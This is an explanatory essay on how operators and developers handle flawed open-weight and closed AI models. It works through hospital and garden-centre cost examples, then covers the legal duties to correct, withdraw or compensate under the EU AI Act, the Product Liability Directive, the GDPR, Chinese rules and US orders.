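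Over those eight weeks the model would produce about 16 wrong doses. If the pharmacist's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ ≈ 56%

The hospital shouldn't use the model for prescriptions while it waits. It should return to an earlier version if it has one that passed its tests and doesn't have the flaw, or have staff write the prescriptions without the model. Testing a replacement also takes three weeks, but the hospital can start now instead of waiting for a release that may be late or may not work. If the developer's correction arrives in the meantime, the hospital can test it the same way.

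If none of the models passes, the hospital should retire the system. This means finding every copy, including any in container images, on laptops or in other departments' fine-tuned versions. It should keep one copy offline in case it needs to investigate prescriptions the model has already written.

The decision is much easier for a garden centre that uses a model to draft 300 product descriptions a week, three of which contain a stray character. An employee who already reads every description spends 30 seconds deleting each stray character, or 90 seconds a week. If choosing and testing a new model takes eight hours, switching would take more than six years to save that much time. The garden centre should wait for the correction, and it needn't hurry to install it when it comes out.

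That would change if the model started describing poisonous plants as safe for pets. The employee might not notice, and a customer could act on the description. The garden centre should then stop using the model for anything about plant safety, even if it still uses the model to describe flowerpots.

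## Who must correct a flawed model under the law

The garden centre could decide whether to keep a flawed model running, but the law requires some other operators and developers to correct a fault, warn people about it, withdraw the product or pay for the harm. The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, but they rarely require anyone to repair a model's weights.

### Developers' duties under the AI Act

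The EU's AI Act treats models separately from the systems that companies build with them. Under the Act, a model's provider is the organisation that develops it and publishes it under its own name. For an open-weight model, this is normally the developer, even if someone else hosts the files.

Article 53 of the Act covers general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Their providers must document a model's training and testing for regulators, explain its abilities and limitations to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. None of these duties requires the provider to correct flaws in the model.

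A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source licence has to provide only the copyright policy and the summary. It doesn't have to provide the explanation of limitations, which an operator looking for the source of a flaw would want most. The operator can therefore be entitled to less information than the customer of a closed model. The European Commission (2025) defends the exemption in its guidelines for model providers, arguing that published weights already provide a high level of transparency, but concedes that they don't necessarily reveal much about the training data.

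Some well-known open-weight models don't qualify for the exemption. The Commission rules out licences that forbid commercial use or require extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences set such a limit at 700 million monthly users.

Models with systemic risk don't qualify either. The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, somewhat more than the 6.3 × 10²⁴ in the earlier cost example. Providers of these models must keep assessing and reducing large-scale risks to public health, security or fundamental rights. This is the closest the Act comes to making developers repair a model, but they can choose how to reduce the risk, and a wrong tax rate would not count as a large-scale risk.

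The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, according to its answers to common questions. Under Article 93, it can ask a provider to comply with Article 53, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 93 covers only providers, so the Commission couldn't use it to make operators stop running copies they had already downloaded.

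Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models they released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. Under the guidelines, developers don't have to retrain these models, or make them unlearn material, where that is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify the gap.

The Commission also treats everything a developer does to a model after its main pre-training run begins as work on the same model. On that reading, DeepSeek-V3 and the seven later versions built on it are legally one model. A developer that corrects a flaw in post-training only has to update its existing documents, but one that pre-trains again has a new model and must prepare new documents.

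### When an operator becomes the provider

The Act doesn't specify how far an operator can change a model before becoming the provider of the changed version. The Commission's answer is that the change has to make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough indicator, it uses a threshold of one third:

computation for the change > ⅓ × computation for the original training

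The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. For the dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the threshold is 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations:

| Change | Operations | Share of the original training |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens | 4.2 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0007% |
| Continued pre-training on 10 billion tokens | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.07% |
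| Restarting after 12 trillion tokens | 1.26 × 10²⁴ | 20% |
| Full retraining | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 100% |

Fine-tuning falls far below the one-third threshold. Even an outsider who used the developer's checkpoint and data to replace the last fifth of the training would not reach it. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the guidelines leave open whether successive changes add up, and it advises companies to keep track of them. This hardly matters for ordinary corrections, because an operator that fine-tuned the model on 100 million tokens every month would need more than 4,000 years to reach the threshold.

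The threshold can be much lower if the operator doesn't know how much computation the original training took and can't estimate it. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission then sets the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations. That would allow only about 79 billion tokens of further training on the 70-billion-parameter model, instead of 5 trillion, and a large project to add a language could exceed that limit. Most operators can avoid this lower threshold, because they can estimate the original computation from the number of parameters and training tokens.

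An operator that passes the threshold by modifying a model has to document only its own changes and the data it added, but full retraining produces a new model. If a group of hospitals retrained Olmo 3 32B without some of its data, the run would take about 10²⁴ operations, ten times the level at which the Commission usually considers a model general-purpose. The hospitals would probably be the new model's provider even if they never published it, because the Commission includes models for internal use that are essential to a service for other people.

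Below the threshold, it is unclear who must keep the documentation accurate. Orrick thinks this duty probably stays with the original provider, although the operator doesn't have to tell that provider what it changed. The seller of a closed model can require operators to report changes in its contracts. An open model with similar terms could lose its exemption, which requires that anyone be free to modify the model.

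Orrick adds that a company publishing a modified model under its own name may become the provider, no matter how little computation it used. Perplexity published its version of DeepSeek-R1 under its own name. A company that did the same in the EU now might take on a provider's duties after only modest fine-tuning.

### Systems built on a model the company can't retrain

Suppose a Belgian company sells recruitment software built on an open-weight model, and finds that the software ranks applicants with Moroccan names lower. The EU AI Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company has duties for the whole system, including the model it didn't make. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act's general exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones.

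Under Article 20, the provider of a high-risk system that doesn't meet the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and users. The company can't retrain the model on better data, but its duty applies to the system, so it could remove names from applications before they reach the model, use a different model or turn the ranking off. If no correction works, it can still comply by withdrawing the software.

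Article 20 also requires the company to investigate the cause if the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The company may be unable to do so, because only the developer has the training data that might explain the ranking. Article 25 is meant to help by requiring the company and its suppliers to agree on what information and assistance the suppliers will provide.

CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) describes an exemption for suppliers that use a free and open-source licence. The developer of an open-weight general-purpose model can't rely on it, because Recital 89 limits the exemption to components "other than general-purpose AI models". Even so, a company that downloads a model usually has no agreement with the developer beyond the licence, and a developer with millions of downloads is unlikely to negotiate a separate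 agreement with each user.

An employer that only uses the recruitment software has a lighter duty. If it has reason to think the software presents a serious risk, it must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities. But an employer that turns a general chatbot into its own recruitment tool can become the provider of a high-risk system.

These duties don't apply yet. Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines. *Article 20* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists start dates of 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as toys.

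### Who pays when a flaw injures someone

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024) entitles an injured person to compensation, which the AI Act does not. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in May 2026). The injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

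The directive treats software as a product. Under its recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles, software includes AI systems, and the providers of those systems count as manufacturers. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. Someone poisoned by a berry that a plant app had labelled edible could therefore claim, but not a job applicant whom a biased model ranked too low, although anti-discrimination laws might help the applicant.

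A manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market. This defence won't help the developer with most pre-training flaws, because they were already in the weights at release. It matters more when a model becomes unsafe later, for example because doctors have changed the recommended dose of a drug.

The manufacturer also loses this defence if the product is unsafe because it lacks a necessary software update and updates are within the manufacturer's control, meaning it can supply them itself or through someone else. An open-weight developer can publish corrected weights but can't install them. Since the definition refers to supplying updates, a commercial developer that left a dangerous flaw uncorrected could well be liable. If it published a correction and the operator ignored it, the developer would have a good defence,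 because the recitals exclude cases where the owner doesn't install an update.

The directive makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by the lack of an update, but it doesn't oblige anyone to publish one. Releasing a better version doesn't by itself make the old one defective, so a developer can publish a correction without conceding that it owes compensation.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its makers develop or supply it outside a commercial activity. A non-profit institute that publishes a model for research would normally be exempt. A company might not be, because giving a product away can still be commercial, for instance if it promotes a paid service. A model published without its training code might not count as open-source software, because the recitals describe such software as having openly shared source code.

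A firm that builds an exempt model into a product is liable for the model's defects. If the maker of the plant app used a non-profit institute's model, the customer could claim from the app maker but not from the institute. If the model came from a commercial developer, the customer might be able to claim the full amount from either company, and whichever paid could seek a share from the other. Most open-source licences disclaim all liability, but neither company could use a disclaimer against the injured person.

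The app maker can't retrain the model, but it can test the app, filter its answers or exclude questions about eating plants. If a customer sues, a court can order the app maker to disclose evidence, but not training data it never had. The court can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that a defect is likely. The app maker would then have to disprove the defect without the training data.

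An operator that tries to repair a model can become liable too. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer. Unless safety rules set another test, a modification is substantial if it changes the product in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee and also increases or changes the danger. A careful correction shouldn't meet that test, but one with a bad side effect might.

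The operator could still escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part of the product that the operator's changes hadn't affected. That is much easier for a mechanic who replaced a car's brakes than for an operator whose fine-tuning changed nearly every weight. The operator's best evidence would be a saved copy of the original model that makes the same mistake.

Each member state has to turn the directive into national law. According to a commentary by the law firm Jones Day on Mondaq, only Hungary had done so by June 2026, while ten other countries had published drafts. The drafts differ on whether a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Sweden and Germany propose to keep this defence, while Finland proposes to leave it out. A manufacturer might therefore have to pay for harm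 from an undetectable backdoor in Finland but not in Germany.

The UK may follow the EU, but British law hasn't changed yet. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, opened a consultation on 8 October 2026 about treating software and AI systems as products. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the final report should follow late that year.

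### Personal data in the weights

A privacy breach alone doesn't lead to compensation under the product liability rules, but the General Data Protection Regulation separately gives people the right to ask an organisation to correct inaccurate personal data about them and, in some circumstances, to delete it. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data must respond. For an open-weight model, that can be the developer during training and the operator afterwards.

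The rules apply to the weights only if the weights contain personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, set out a standard for this in Opinion 28/2024. It considers a model anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of obtaining personal data about people in the training text, from the weights or through prompts. A model that reproduces somebody's medical history from that text is not anonymous by that standard.

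The Board also said that if a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, authorities can fine the developer, restrict its use of the data or order it to delete the unlawful part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, they can order it to delete the whole dataset or the model itself. In deciding whether such an order would be proportionate, they can consider whether the developer could correct the problem by retraining, so a developer might retrain a model to avoid having to delete it.

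The Board also expects an operator that deploys somebody else's model to make a suitable check on whether the developer trained it lawfully. The operator might look at where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a violation. For most open-weight models, it will find little beyond the developer's public summary. If the model is truly anonymous, a violation by the developer doesn't make the operator's use of the model unlawful.

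Few operators could prove that they had deleted someone's data from a model. It is unsettled whether unlearning, or an output filter like the one planned for Apertus, would satisfy a deletion request.

In 2024 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a complaint because ChatGPT gave the wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date and could only block it along with everything else about the person. The operator of an open-weight model could try to edit that one fact.

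### A Chinese rule and an American order

China comes closer to requiring repair. Under Article 14 of its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem through measures such as training the model further, and report it to the authorities. An earlier draft gave providers three months to use further training or similar means to keep the content from recurring, but the final text has no such deadline.

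Under this rule, the provider is whoever offers the service to the public in mainland China. A company that runs a public chatbot there on a downloaded Qwen model therefore has to correct the model, even though Alibaba trained it. The rule covers only illegal content, so the company could leave ordinary mistakes uncorrected. Fine-tuning may be enough to comply, since the rule doesn't require proof that the illegal content is gone from the weights.

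American authorities have sometimes ordered a company to delete a model. The Federal Trade Commission's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required it to delete images collected through its facial recognition system, along with any algorithms developed from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. That order applied to one company, which knew who had received its images, whereas the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't know who has a copy.

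### Whether duties belong upstream or downstream

Many of these rules leave room for argument about whether the upstream developer or the downstream operator should be responsible. The European Parliament debated part of this in October 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm from their models.

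Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, compared a harmful model to an exploding phone charger, for which people hold the manufacturer liable. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules. The comparison suits a finished product better than a downloaded model, because an operator may have altered the model or used it in a way the developer never intended.

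*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines the choice in more detail. The best argument for placing duties on upstream developers is that they are few and well funded, and know things about the model that others don't. One correction by the developer can also save thousands of operators from each trying to fix the same flaw. Operators who modify a model may not know enough about it to recognise the risks they create.

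The best argument for downstream duties is that the danger depends on what people do with the model. A developer can't foresee every modification or use, and if it had to answer for all of them, it might restrict its models or stop publishing the weights. An operator knows what its own system does and can switch it off.

Williams and colleagues expect that rules on upstream developers will be necessary. They would place direct duties on people who modify models only where those people could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. They are mainly concerned with changes that give a model dangerous abilities or remove its safeguards. An operator trying to correct an everyday error is in a different position, because it is often the only party able to stop the harm quickly but may be unable to find the cause.

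For everyday flaws, it makes sense to require the operator to stop a harmful use and the developer to publish what it knows about the flaw. The AI Act already imposes much of the operator's duty for high-risk systems. But the developer of an exempt open-weight model has no general duty under the Act to tell operators about a flaw it discovers after release. Such a duty would be a small burden and wouldn't require the developer to reach every copy. DeepSeek, for example, could have started by adding a sentence about Terminus to the download page for V3.1.
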